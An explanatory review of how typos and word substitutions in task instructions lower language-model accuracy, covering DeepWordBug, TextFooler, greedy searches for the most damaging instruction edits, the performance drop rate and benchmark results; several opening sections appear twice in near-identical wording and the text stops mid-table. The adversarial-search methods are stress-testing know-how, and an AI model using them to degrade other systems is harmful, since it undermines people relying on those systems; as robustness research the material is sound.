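# Perturbed and noisy instructions in language models, and self-denoising as a defence

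## Task instructions, samples and what it means to perturb them

A perturbed instruction tells a language model what task to do but contains typing errors, swapped words or similar changes. The changes are usually small enough that a person could still tell what the task is. Researchers study such instructions because language models often perform worse when given them. In self-denoising, one of several proposed remedies, the model first rewrites the instruction into a clean one, then does the task using the rewritten version.

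A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. With only that training, it may respond to a question with another question, because that can be the most likely continuation. Developers therefore usually train the model further on many tasks, each with a written instruction and correct responses. This step, called instruction tuning, produces an instruction-following model, which can often do an unfamiliar task from a description alone ("zero-shot"). *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) describes zero-shot use as the main motivation for instruction tuning and notes that a model too sensitive to the wording of its instructions would be of limited practical use.

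### How an instruction meets a sample

In most of the relevant experiments, the model receives a task instruction and a sample. The instruction describes what to do and stays the same across samples. The sample is one input to which the instruction applies, such as a film review. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) gives this instruction for judging sentiment: "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'". The instruction is followed by a placeholder. For each review, software fills the placeholder, sends the whole text to the model and records the label it returns.

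Agrawal and colleagues show two perturbed versions of the same instruction. DeepWordBug, a program that edits letters, changed "Evaluate" to "Evaluane" and "classify" to "clahsify". TextFooler, a program that replaces whole words, turned the opening into "Estimating the emotion". The misspelt version is still hard to misread. The reworded version contains only real words, but it is ungrammatical, and "emotion" does not mean quite the same thing as "sentiment". Both versions keep the labels "positive" and "negative", because the experiment did not allow class labels or very common words to be edited. Any loss of accuracy therefore can't be due to the permitted answers missing from the instruction.

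*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes the combined input as [P, x], where P is the instruction (which it calls the prompt) and x is the sample. In the "few-shot" arrangement, which adds a few worked examples E, the input becomes [P, E, x].

An error in P matters more than an error in x. Suppose someone runs 1,000 reviews through the sentiment instruction. A typo in one review can change only that review's label, which moves accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A typo in the instruction is present in all 1,000 inputs and could change any of the labels. Agrawal and colleagues observe that the model may then misunderstand the task and "fail on all samples". That is the extreme case, and more often only some answers change.

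For a question about instructions, the number of instructions tested matters more than the number of samples. A thousand answers obtained under one damaged instruction measure the effect of that instruction precisely but give little information about the effect of another. Agrawal and colleagues tested on more than 8,000 samples but on eighteen clean instructions, six for each of three datasets.

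### Three places for an error

Errors can occur in the instruction, in the sample, or anywhere in a user's message, and published findings about "noisy instructions" or "noisy prompts" come from all three settings.

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) separates the instruction from the text it applies to. In one example, the instruction to rewrite "the givdn paragraphu" in a shorter form contains typos, while the paragraph itself is clean. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses "instructions" differently. It adds errors to the question sentences of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Each question is a separate input with its own answer, so these errors perturb the samples, and a bad error in one question doesn't affect the others.

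*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) is an example of the third setting. It puts errors in the user prompt, which is the message a user sends, and not in the system prompt, which is the standing text a developer places before that message. The errors mainly reduced the models' ability to follow instructions and left translation quality largely unharmed, so someone who measured only translation quality might have concluded that the errors had no effect.

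*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to prompt changes, found that the impact of a perturbation depends strongly on which part of the prompt it targets. A performance drop measured on misspelt questions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of misspelt instructions. Category names can also mislead. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) has a category for stress on "task instructions", but it covers conflicting instructions, and misspellings come under "surface form".

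### Where the question came from

Earlier research on robustness to altered text concentrated on samples. AdvGLUE, a benchmark from 2021, is typical in that it consists of sentences altered to make models give wrong answers about them. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) altered the instructions instead. They fine-tuned T5, an openly available model, on a collection of tasks with paragraph-long definitions, then tested it on 154 further tasks after deleting, inserting, replacing or shuffling words in the definitions. Without worked examples, the edits lowered performance, shuffling most of all. With two worked examples in the prompt, most of the loss disappeared, and examples under a randomly chosen wrong definition mostly beat the right definition on its own. At about the same time, Sun and colleagues tested correct instructions in unfamiliar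 wording. They had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for more than 80 benchmark tasks, and compared these with phrasings used in the models' training. Their text reports that accuracy fell by over five percentage points on average with the new wording, though the overall losses in their table range from 2.2 to 5.6 points depending on the model. In a further test on one model, an instruction used in training for a different task did better than a correct instruction in new words.

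That last result makes it hard to treat typos as an entirely separate problem, since a misspelt instruction is usually also absent from the model's training data. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues combined both problems in a single benchmark of misspelt, reworded and padded instructions. Agrawal and colleagues then studied remedies, arguing that most existing defences dealt with damaged samples.

### Accidental errors and searched-for errors

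Some errors arise independently of the model that receives them. People mistype. Speech recognition produces wrong words, most of which are still real words. Optical character recognition, which converts scanned pages to text, confuses characters that look alike, so it tends to produce non-words. Wang and colleagues imitated each source separately. For speech, they trained a small model on correct transcripts paired with a recogniser's output. For scanning, they swapped characters within 36 groups of lookalikes. For typing, they mixed common misspellings, neighbouring keys and random letters. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) also studies both voice and keyboard errors.

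Such noise is common, though its exact frequency is uncertain. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check 500 real messages to a chatbot and found noise in more than 40% of them. That figure includes grammatical mistakes and irrelevant content as well as typos, and it depends on GPT-4's judgement of what counts as an error. It also covers only chat messages. Developers probably proofread a task instruction more carefully when they write it once and reuse it for months, but I know of nothing in these studies that measures how often such instructions contain errors.

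## Task instructions, samples and what it means to perturb them

A perturbed instruction is a task description, written for a language model, that contains typing errors, swapped words or similar changes. The changes are usually small enough that a person could still tell what the task is. Researchers study such instructions because language models often perform worse when a task description contains errors. In self-denoising, one of several proposed remedies, the model first writes a clean version of the instruction, then follows that version to do the task.

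A large language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. With only this training, the model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore usually train it further on many tasks, each with a written instruction and correct responses. This step, called instruction tuning, produces an instruction-following model, which can often do an unfamiliar task from a description alone ("zero-shot"). Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, call zero-shot use the main motivation for instruction tuning and note that too much sensitivity to phrasing would greatly limit a model's usefulness.

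### How an instruction meets a sample

In most of the relevant experiments, the model receives a text made up of a task instruction and a sample. The instruction describes what to do and stays the same for every sample. The sample is one input to which the instruction applies, such as a film review. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) use the instruction "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'", followed by a placeholder. Software replaces the placeholder with a review, sends the whole text to the model and records the label it returns.

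Agrawal and colleagues show two damaged versions of the same instruction. DeepWordBug, a program that edits letters, changed "Evaluate" to "Evaluane" and "classify" to "clahsify". TextFooler, a program that replaces whole words, changed the opening to "Estimating the emotion". The misspelt version is still easy to understand. The reworded version contains only real words, but it is ungrammatical, and "emotion" does not mean quite the same thing as "sentiment". Both versions keep the labels "positive" and "negative", because the experiment did not allow edits to class labels or very common words. A missing list of permitted answers therefore cannot explain any loss of accuracy.

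*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes the combined input as [P, x], where P is the instruction (which it calls the prompt) and x is the sample. A "few-shot" input, [P, E, x], also includes a few worked examples, E.

An error in P can matter more than an error in x. Suppose someone runs 1,000 reviews through the sentiment instruction. A typo in one review can change only that review's label, so it moves accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A typo in the instruction appears in all 1,000 inputs. Agrawal and colleagues observe that the model may then misunderstand the task and "fail on all samples". Total failure is the extreme case, and more often only some of the answers change.

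The number of instructions tested matters more than the number of samples when an experiment studies the effect of perturbing instructions. A thousand answers obtained under one damaged instruction measure the effect of that instruction precisely, but we learn little from them about the effect of another. Agrawal and colleagues tested on more than 8,000 samples but only eighteen clean instructions, six for each of three datasets.

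### Instruction, sample or whole message

Results published as "noisy instructions" or "prompt errors" cover errors in the instruction, in the sample, or anywhere in the message a user types.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, separate the instruction from the sample. In one of their examples, the instruction asks the model to rewrite "the givdn paragraphu" in a shorter form, while the paragraph itself stays clean. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, use the word "instructions" differently. They put errors into the question sentences of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Each question is a separate input with its own answer, so they perturbed the samples, and a bad error in one question doesn't affect the others.

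*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) adds errors to the user prompt, which is the whole message a user sends, but not to the system prompt, the standing text a developer places before it. The errors mainly made the models worse at following instructions. They did not reduce translation quality, so someone who measured only that might have concluded that the errors had no effect.

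*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to prompt changes, found that a perturbation's effect depends strongly on which part of the prompt it targets. A drop in performance on misspelt questions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of misspelt instructions. Category names can also mislead. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) has a group for perturbed "task instructions", but it covers conflicting instructions, and misspellings come under "surface form".

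### Where the question came from

Earlier research on robustness to altered text concentrated on samples. AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, is typical in that it consists of sentences altered so that models give wrong answers about them. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) altered the instructions instead. They fine-tuned T5, an openly available model, on a collection of tasks whose instructions were paragraph-long definitions, then tested it on 154 further tasks after deleting, inserting, replacing or shuffling words in the definitions. Without worked examples, the edits lowered performance, shuffling most of all. With two worked examples in the prompt, most of the loss disappeared, and examples with a randomly chosen wrong definition mostly gave better results than the correct definition alone. At about the same time, Sun and colleagues studied correct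 instructions in new wording. They had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for more than 80 benchmark tasks, and compared these with phrasings from the models' training data. They report that the new wording lowered accuracy by over five percentage points on average, though the overall losses in their table range from 2.2 to 5.6 points depending on the model. In a further test, one model did better with a training instruction for a different task than with a correct instruction in new words.

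That last result makes it hard to treat typos as an entirely separate problem, since a misspelt instruction is usually also missing from the training data. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues combined misspelt, reworded and padded instructions in one benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues then studied remedies for damaged instructions, arguing that most existing methods dealt with damaged samples.

### Accidental errors and searched-for errors

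Some errors do not depend on the model that receives them. People mistype, and speech recognition produces wrong words, most of which are still real words. Optical character recognition, which converts scanned pages to text, confuses similar-looking characters and so tends to produce non-words. Wang and colleagues imitated each source separately. For speech, they trained small models on correct transcripts paired with a recogniser's output. For scanning, they swapped characters within 36 groups of lookalikes. For typing, they combined common misspellings with neighbouring-key and random-letter errors. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) also covers both voice and keyboard errors.

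Such noise is common, though how common is uncertain. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check 500 real messages to a chatbot and found noise in more than 40% of them. That figure includes grammatical mistakes and irrelevant content as well as typos, and it depends on GPT-4's judgement of what counts as an error. A task instruction that a developer writes once and reuses for months probably gets more proofreading than a chat message.

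Other errors come from a search. A program tries many edits, runs the model on each candidate and keeps whichever edit does the most harm. Zhu and colleagues state the aim as an optimisation problem. Given a clean instruction P and a dataset of samples x with correct answers y, find the permitted change δ that achieves

maximum over δ of Σ loss(model([P + δ, x]), y)

where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one, and the sum runs over every sample. The single δ has to do damage across the whole dataset, which is the reuse of the instruction turned into an objective. Agrawal and colleagues generated their perturbations in the same spirit, with a search that repeatedly keeps the edit causing the largest drop in performance.

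Adversarial perturbations can look like ordinary typing mistakes, such as "clahsify". Zhu and colleagues rely on this resemblance. They say they aim to simulate mistakes that ordinary users make, and they use "adversarial prompt" for both innocent and hostile errors, which they concede is a slight abuse of terminology. The term often refers elsewhere to an attempt to extract harmful output, but it doesn't here. In their human study, at least 85% of participants found the generated prompts acceptable. This is decent evidence that a person could have written them, but it doesn't show how often anyone would. Gu and colleagues regard adversarial perturbations as worst cases that seldom occur in the real world.

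Both views can be right, as long as the drop in performance from a searched-for error isn't taken as the drop to expect from an accidental one. Each adversarial prompt in *PromptRobust* took on average about 100 passes through the dataset to find, whereas accidental typos are not selected for the harm they do. Random edits are closer to accidental errors. Alajrami and colleagues alter a random letter or two in a quarter of the words, although five misspellings in a twenty-word instruction is still a lot. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing searched-for and random substitutions at the same positions in the text, so that any difference comes from the choice of replacement.

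### Accuracy and the performance drop rate

Accuracy is the share of samples for which the model gives the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare damage across tasks and models that start from very different levels, and for that they introduced the performance drop rate, or PDR:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy with the perturbed instruction ÷ accuracy with the clean instruction)

If a model labels 80% of reviews correctly with the clean instruction and 70% with the perturbed one, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875, so the PDR is 0.125. Accuracy has fallen by 10 percentage points, which is an eighth of its original value. A PDR of zero means no change, and a negative PDR means that the perturbed instruction worked better than the clean one, which occasionally happens.

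Confusing relative drops with percentage-point drops produces large mistakes. *PromptRobust* reports average relative drops of roughly 20% for character-level edits and 33% for word-level edits. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which applies such findings to people who represent themselves in court, cites them as "performance drops of roughly 20% to 33%" without stating the scale. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, a relative drop of 33% leaves about 54%, whereas a loss of 33 percentage points would leave 47%. At 50% clean accuracy, the corresponding figures are about 34% and 17%. Sun and colleagues report losses in percentage points, which need converting before they are compared with a PDR. For example, a loss of five points from 60% is a PDR of 0.083.

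PDR also does not account for guessing. In a task with two equally common classes, random guessing scores about 50%, so only accuracy above 50% reflects skill. The following figures are worked examples for such a task, not measurements.

| Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Points lost | PDR | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 84% | 12 | 0.125 | 26% |
| 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.125 | 33% |
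| 60% | 52.5% | 7.5 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 30 | 0.375 | 100% |

Three of the rows have the same PDR, yet the loss of real skill ranges from a quarter to three quarters. In the last row, the model is only guessing, but its PDR is 0.375, which could look like moderate damage to someone used to a scale from 0 to 1. In a balanced two-class task, a PDR above 0.5 always means worse than chance. Zhu and colleagues report an average PDR of 0.83 for Vicuna, an open chat model, on the film-review dataset SST-2. Even if its clean accuracy were perfect, that drop would leave an accuracy of 17%. Random guessing would do far better, so Vicuna must often have given the opposite label or no usable label, and PDR doesn't distinguish between these failures.

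Agrawal and colleagues apply the defence to both the perturbed and the clean instruction when calculating PDR, so a defence can improve its PDR by lowering clean accuracy. For example, if an undefended model scored 80% on clean instructions and 70% on perturbed ones, a defence that reduced both scores to 60% would have a perfect PDR of zero despite making the model worse. This problem does not affect their results, because average clean accuracy was 80.1% for the undefended models and between 79.1% and 80.0% for every defence they tried.

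## How character-level and word-level perturbations are made

Agrawal and colleagues took their edits from DeepWordBug, which changes letters, and TextFooler, which changes words. Both programs are older than instruction-following models. Their designers wrote them to attack classifiers, which label a text and give each possible label a confidence score. The programs alter one text at a time. Both are "black-box" attacks, meaning the attacker can submit texts and read the scores but knows nothing about the model's internals.

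### DeepWordBug

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, describe a program that scores each word by its effect on the classifier, then misspells the highest-scoring words.

The simplest score replaces a word with a marker for "unknown word" and measures the fall in confidence. If F is the classifier's confidence in its original label, then

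score of word i = F(original text) − F(text with word i marked unknown)

Three other scores use only part of the text, which suits networks that read word by word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the temporal head score is F("This is definitely my favorite") − F("This is definitely my"). The temporal tail score uses the text from "favorite" onward and is F("favorite restaurant") − F("restaurant"). The combined score adds the two, with an adjustable weight on the tail.

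DeepWordBug then goes down the ranked list and makes one small edit to each word. It can change "Team" to "Taem" by swapping two neighbouring letters, "Texm" by substituting a letter, "Tem" by deleting one or "Tezam" by inserting one. The program limits the total edit distance, which is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the new text from the old. A swap adds two to this distance, and each of the other edits adds one. The program keeps editing until it reaches the limit, without checking along the way whether the label has changed.

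The effect of an attack depends mostly on which words are misspelled. With a budget of 30, misspelling random words lowered the accuracy of one word-based classifier by about 7% of its original value, averaged over eight datasets. Misspelling the words with the highest temporal tail scores lowered it by 68%. The type of edit made little difference, but this may not hold for current models. The classifier looked up each word in a fixed dictionary, so almost any misspelling became the same "unknown" entry. Current language models usually break an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, so "Taem" and "Tezam" become different inputs.

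### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, objected that misspellings make sentences look unnatural. They wanted altered text to read fluently, keep its meaning and get the same label from a person as the original. Their program, TextFooler, therefore replaces whole words with near-synonyms. One of its targets was BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words.

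TextFooler also begins by ranking words, but it deletes each word instead of marking it unknown. If the label stays the same, the word's importance is the fall in confidence in that label. If the label changes, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label. For example, if deleting "dull" from a review lowers confidence in "negative" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises confidence in "positive" from 0.1 to 0.7, the importance of "dull" is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The program drops stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") from the ranking.

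For each remaining word, starting with the most important, TextFooler looks for replacements in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that a program can calculate how close two words are. Ordinary embeddings can place opposites close together, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. TextFooler therefore uses a "counter-fitted" embedding, whose designers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, compares the new sentence with the old one using a separate network, and discards candidates that change the sentence too much.

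Finally, TextFooler tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. As with DeepWordBug, the ranking matters a great deal. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% under the full attack, but only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions.

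### Searching for a damaging instruction

To attack instructions instead of single samples, Agrawal and colleagues adapted TextAttack, a software framework for such attacks, and searched for edits that lower performance on the whole task. Their search has four components:

- The transformations are the edits it may try. For character-level perturbations these are DeepWordBug's substitutions, insertions and deletions, and for word-level perturbations they are replacements from TextFooler's embedding.
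- The constraints rule out any edit to a stop word or a class label.
- The goal function gives each candidate instruction a number, which is higher when the candidate causes a larger drop in performance.
- The query limit caps how many candidates the search may score.

In each round, the search applies the transformations to the current instruction and discards results that break a constraint. It scores the others, up to the query limit, and starts the next round from the most damaging one. The search ends when no permitted edit remains or the queries run out. It is "greedy" because it takes the most damaging edit it finds in each round and never revisits earlier choices.

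One of their instructions for film reviews is "Analyze the tone of this statement and respond with either 'positive' or 'negative'". This example assumes a clean accuracy of 90%, a limit of seven queries, and one misspelling per round for each of four words. The constraints remove "teh" for "the" and "positve" for "positive" before the search uses any queries on them. All accuracies in the table are invented.

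| Round | Edit tried | Accuracy | Points lost since the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Analyze" to "Anolyze" | 88% | 2 | |
| 1 | "tone" to "tne" | 83% | 7 | kept |
| 1 | "statement" to "statemment" | 87% | 3 | |
| 1 | "respond" to "resqond" | 85% | 5 | |
| 2 | "Analyze" to "Anolyze" | 81% | 9 | |
| 2 | "tne" to "tnxe" | 82% | 8 | |
| 2 | "statement" to "statemment" | 78% | 12 | kept |
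| 2 | "respond" to "resqond" | | | no queries left |

Every edit in round 2 is made to an instruction that already contains "tne". The final instruction begins "Analyze the tne of this statemment", and its PDR is 1 − 78/90, or about 0.13.

A greedy search can miss more damaging combinations of edits, although Agrawal and colleagues call its result the optimal perturbation. In the example, "Anolyze" and "resqond" might have done more harm together than the two edits the search kept, but it never tried that pair without "tne". The published algorithm also doesn't compare the winner of a round with the instruction it replaces. If every candidate in round 2 had lowered the score by fewer than seven points in total, the search would still have adopted one of them and finished with a less damaging instruction than it had after round 1.

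TextAttack normally stops a search once the goal function reaches a threshold. With a threshold of five points, the search in the example would have ended after round 1. Agrawal and colleagues removed this early stopping, so their search continues even after the instruction has become much worse. The severity of their perturbations therefore depends partly on the query limit, whose value they do not report.

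The search also omits some of TextFooler's safeguards. Jin and colleagues checked parts of speech and sentence similarity, but Agrawal and colleagues list constraints only on stop words and class labels. The missing checks may help explain awkward replacements such as "Estimating the emotion".

### Random noise

Alajrami and colleagues make noisy instructions without any search, using six generators that never query the model under test. Five follow earlier work by Gu and colleagues, and the sixth adds misspellings. The examples below all start from the instruction "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form". The two deletion examples are illustrations, and the others come from Alajrami and colleagues.

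| Generator | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words | Removes words such as "the" and "of" | "Rewrite given paragraph shorter, easier understand form" |
| Shuffle words | Moves 25% of the words and keeps the others in order | "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form" |
| Delete words | Removes a random 25% of the words | "Rewrite the given paragraph in to understand form" |
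| Replace words | Hides a random 25% of the words and has BERT fill the gaps | "Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it" |
| Insert words | Adds gaps equal to about 25% of the word count and has BERT fill them | "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better" |
| Add misspellings | Puts a typo into a random 25% of the words | "Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm" |

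The typos come from deleting a letter, swapping neighbouring letters, inserting a vowel or substituting a random character. DeepWordBug uses nearly the same operations, so the two methods differ mainly in how they choose which words to change.

The effect of a random edit depends on which words it changes. Deleting "the" does little harm, but the random deletion in the table removes both "shorter" and "easier", and nobody could recover the full request from what remains. BERT's replacements can also change the request, because BERT picks a word that fits the context whether or not it means the same as the hidden one. Replacing "given" with "previous" is fairly harmless here, but replacing "shorter" with "new" removes a requirement, and a model that then wrote a long paragraph would be following the instruction it received.

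The greedy search leaves stop words unchanged, while one of the random generators removes them all. Neither approach therefore covers every kind of error that can occur in a real instruction.

### Whether the edits keep the meaning

A drop in accuracy is evidence of fragility only if the edited instruction still means the same thing. This is usually safe to assume for misspellings. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a misspelling preserves meaning as long as readers can correct it.

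Some misspellings, however, produce a different real word. Gao and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because there are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words. They treat a misspelling as a random string, but a misspelling is always close to a real word, and short words often differ from other real words by only one letter. Deleting the last letter of "Team", their example, gives "Tea", and adding a letter at the front can give "Steam". The surrounding words would normally still show what the writer meant.

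Replacing whole words is riskier. Jin and colleagues had two judges rate each text altered by TextFooler as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for a dataset of sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and TextFooler averaged 3.28, below 4 ("agree"). In one of their examples, a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's outputs.

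I find the second measurement more convincing because it tests the property in dispute. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) reports similar evidence. Crowd workers rated substitutions from four attacks on a scale from 1 to 7. TextFooler's were rated best, but fewer than a quarter of them scored above 5. Morris and colleagues also tightened TextFooler's limits until its output better matched human judgement, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of its apparent success against classifiers therefore came from substitutions that people would not accept.

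These studies concern samples, but the same kind of error occurs in instructions. Agrawal and colleagues give several pairs of clean and perturbed instructions for a task about the logical relation between two sentences. In one, "the given pair of sentences" becomes "the made coupling of condemns", and in another, "the given sentences" becomes "the offered penalty". Both replacements draw on the legal sense of "sentence" instead of the grammatical one. The embedding has a single vector for each spelling, so the two senses have the same neighbours. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of "shows" becoming "testify" in a sentence about a man showing someone money. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that attacks using synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, also fail to account for word senses.

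Agrawal and colleagues also compared sentence embeddings of the clean and perturbed instructions, and found that TextFooler's versions were less similar to the originals than DeepWordBug's. Someone who had never seen the clean instruction might well not know what "the made coupling of condemns" refers to. Some of the accuracy lost under word-level perturbation may therefore reflect missing information that even a better reader couldn't fully restore.

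*Brittlebench* checks more systematically whether perturbations preserve meaning. It counts meaning as preserved if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains everything needed to reach it. The check covers four kinds of edit that seemed most likely to change the meaning: typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. The language model GPT-5 judged 2,400 cases, 100 for each edit on each of six benchmarks, and found that five had lost crucial information, which gives the reported preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures involved words essential to a question's logic, such as "greater than", or small words linking quantities, such as "of" and "to".

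Three expert annotators labelled a smaller set, with 35 cases for each combination of edit and benchmark. They agreed with one another 89% of the time, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5 alone and may be too high. If GPT-5 also found almost no failures in the smaller set, most of the 6% disagreement must come from cases that the annotators marked as damaged and GPT-5 did not.

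The result supports treating ordinary typos as harmless to meaning, at least in benchmark questions. It does not support treating TextFooler's substitutions the same way, because none of the four edits replaces a word with a supposed synonym. An equivalent check for instructions would also be harder to pass, since the correct answer would have to stay the same for every sample. Replacing "sentiment" with "emotion" might preserve the answer for most film reviews but change it for a few, such as an admiring review of a film that made the critic cry.

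## How much accuracy perturbed instructions cost

Few studies perturb only the instruction. In two recent ones, misspelt or reworded instructions lowered the accuracy of undefended models by about 2 to 17 percentage points on average. Many more studies put errors in the questions or anywhere in the prompt. These include newer and stronger models, but their results can't isolate the accuracy loss caused by the instruction.

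### Edits to the instruction alone

Agrawal and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, on three tasks with two possible answers each. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable; in QNLI, whether a passage contains the answer to a question; and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive or negative. Each task had six instructions, three that described the task directly and three that gave the model a role, such as "a grammar identification system". The greedy search perturbed each instruction but left the samples clean, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

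The table gives the performance drop rate (PDR) without any defence. Each figure is an average over everything that its row doesn't specify.

| Results for | PDR |
|---|---|
| TextFooler (word-level) | 0.174 |
| DeepWordBug (character-level) | 0.077 |
| Llama 3 | 0.192 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.059 |
| CoLA | 0.102 |
| QNLI | 0.140 |
| SST-2 | 0.134 |

The overall average relative drop in accuracy is about 0.125. Clean accuracy averaged 80.1%, so the typical loss was about 10 percentage points, with roughly 14 for TextFooler and 6 for DeepWordBug. These point losses are approximate because each is the product of two averages.

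Llama 3's relative loss of accuracy was more than three times Flan-T5's, although Llama 3 has about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The two models also differ in design and training, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Flan-T5's instruction tuning included these same three tasks, so it may recognise a sentiment task from a review and the words "positive" and "negative", even when the rest of the instruction is garbled.

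Both kinds of edit did less damage here than in *PromptRobust*, where the average PDRs were about 0.20 for character edits and 0.33 for word edits. Those figures are for models from 2023 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress. In both, replacing words did more harm than misspelling them.

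*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used random edits instead of the search. Its benchmark, NoisyPromptBench, has eight instructions for each of five classification tasks. A program makes four to eight misspellings or word replacements in an instruction, or adds random strings or irrelevant phrases such as "and 1+1=2". The next table shows average accuracy before any training against noise, with the points lost in brackets.

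| Model | Clean | TextFooler edits | DeepWordBug edits | Random strings | Irrelevant phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B) | 55.10% | 37.66% (17.44) | 43.37% (11.73) | 49.40% (5.70) | 47.65% (7.45) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.25% | 68.47% (6.78) | 72.13% (3.12) | 75.21% (0.04) | 70.13% (5.12) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.00% | 76.30% (3.70) | 74.63% (5.37) | 79.42% (0.58) | 76.91% (3.09) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.20% | 82.64% (1.56) | 71.93% (12.27) | 82.48% (1.72) | 80.85% (3.35) |

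Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, has PDRs of 0.32 for word replacements and 0.21 for misspellings. These are close to the *PromptRobust* averages, even though nobody searched for the most damaging edits. Word replacement cut its accuracy on film reviews from 80.04% to 52.04%, which is little better than guessing. On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, it scored 29.87% with clean instructions, well below chance. Alpaca's average therefore includes a task it could not do properly even with clean instructions.

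Qwen2.5-7B is the same size as Alpaca but lost much less accuracy, with PDRs of 0.09 and 0.04. Larger Qwen models lose less from word replacement but more from misspelling. The 72B model scored slightly below the 7B model with misspelt instructions, although it scored nearly nine points higher with clean ones.

One possible explanation is damage to the answer labels. Agrawal and colleagues protected the labels from editing, but one of Yang and colleagues' examples of a misspelt instruction includes "Acceptabe" in place of "Acceptable". A model that copied the misspelt label would be marked wrong under strict scoring, even if it had judged the sentence correctly. Larger models might copy labels more faithfully. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and they give only averages across tasks for the 72B model, so the cause is unclear.

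Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.67 points higher on one task with random strings in the instruction than without them. The large losses are harder to attribute to noise, but the exact figures depend on a benchmark whose clean instructions contain a mistake. The instructions for QNLI ask for "entailment" or "not_equivalent", although the negative label for that task is "not_entailment".

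### Edits anywhere in the prompt

*Brittlebench*, which Meta researchers revised in October 2026, covers a wider range of models and edits. It applies perturbations to existing benchmarks, including six sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. The perturbations fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits include typos, extra spaces, deleted stop words, and split or merged words.
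- Padding adds characters such as spaces, quotation marks or newlines at the start and end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases are rewordings of the question by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

For each group, the researchers found the perturbation that lowered a model's accuracy most on each benchmark, then averaged these drops across the six benchmarks. The table gives the averages in percentage points for prompts without worked examples.

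| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
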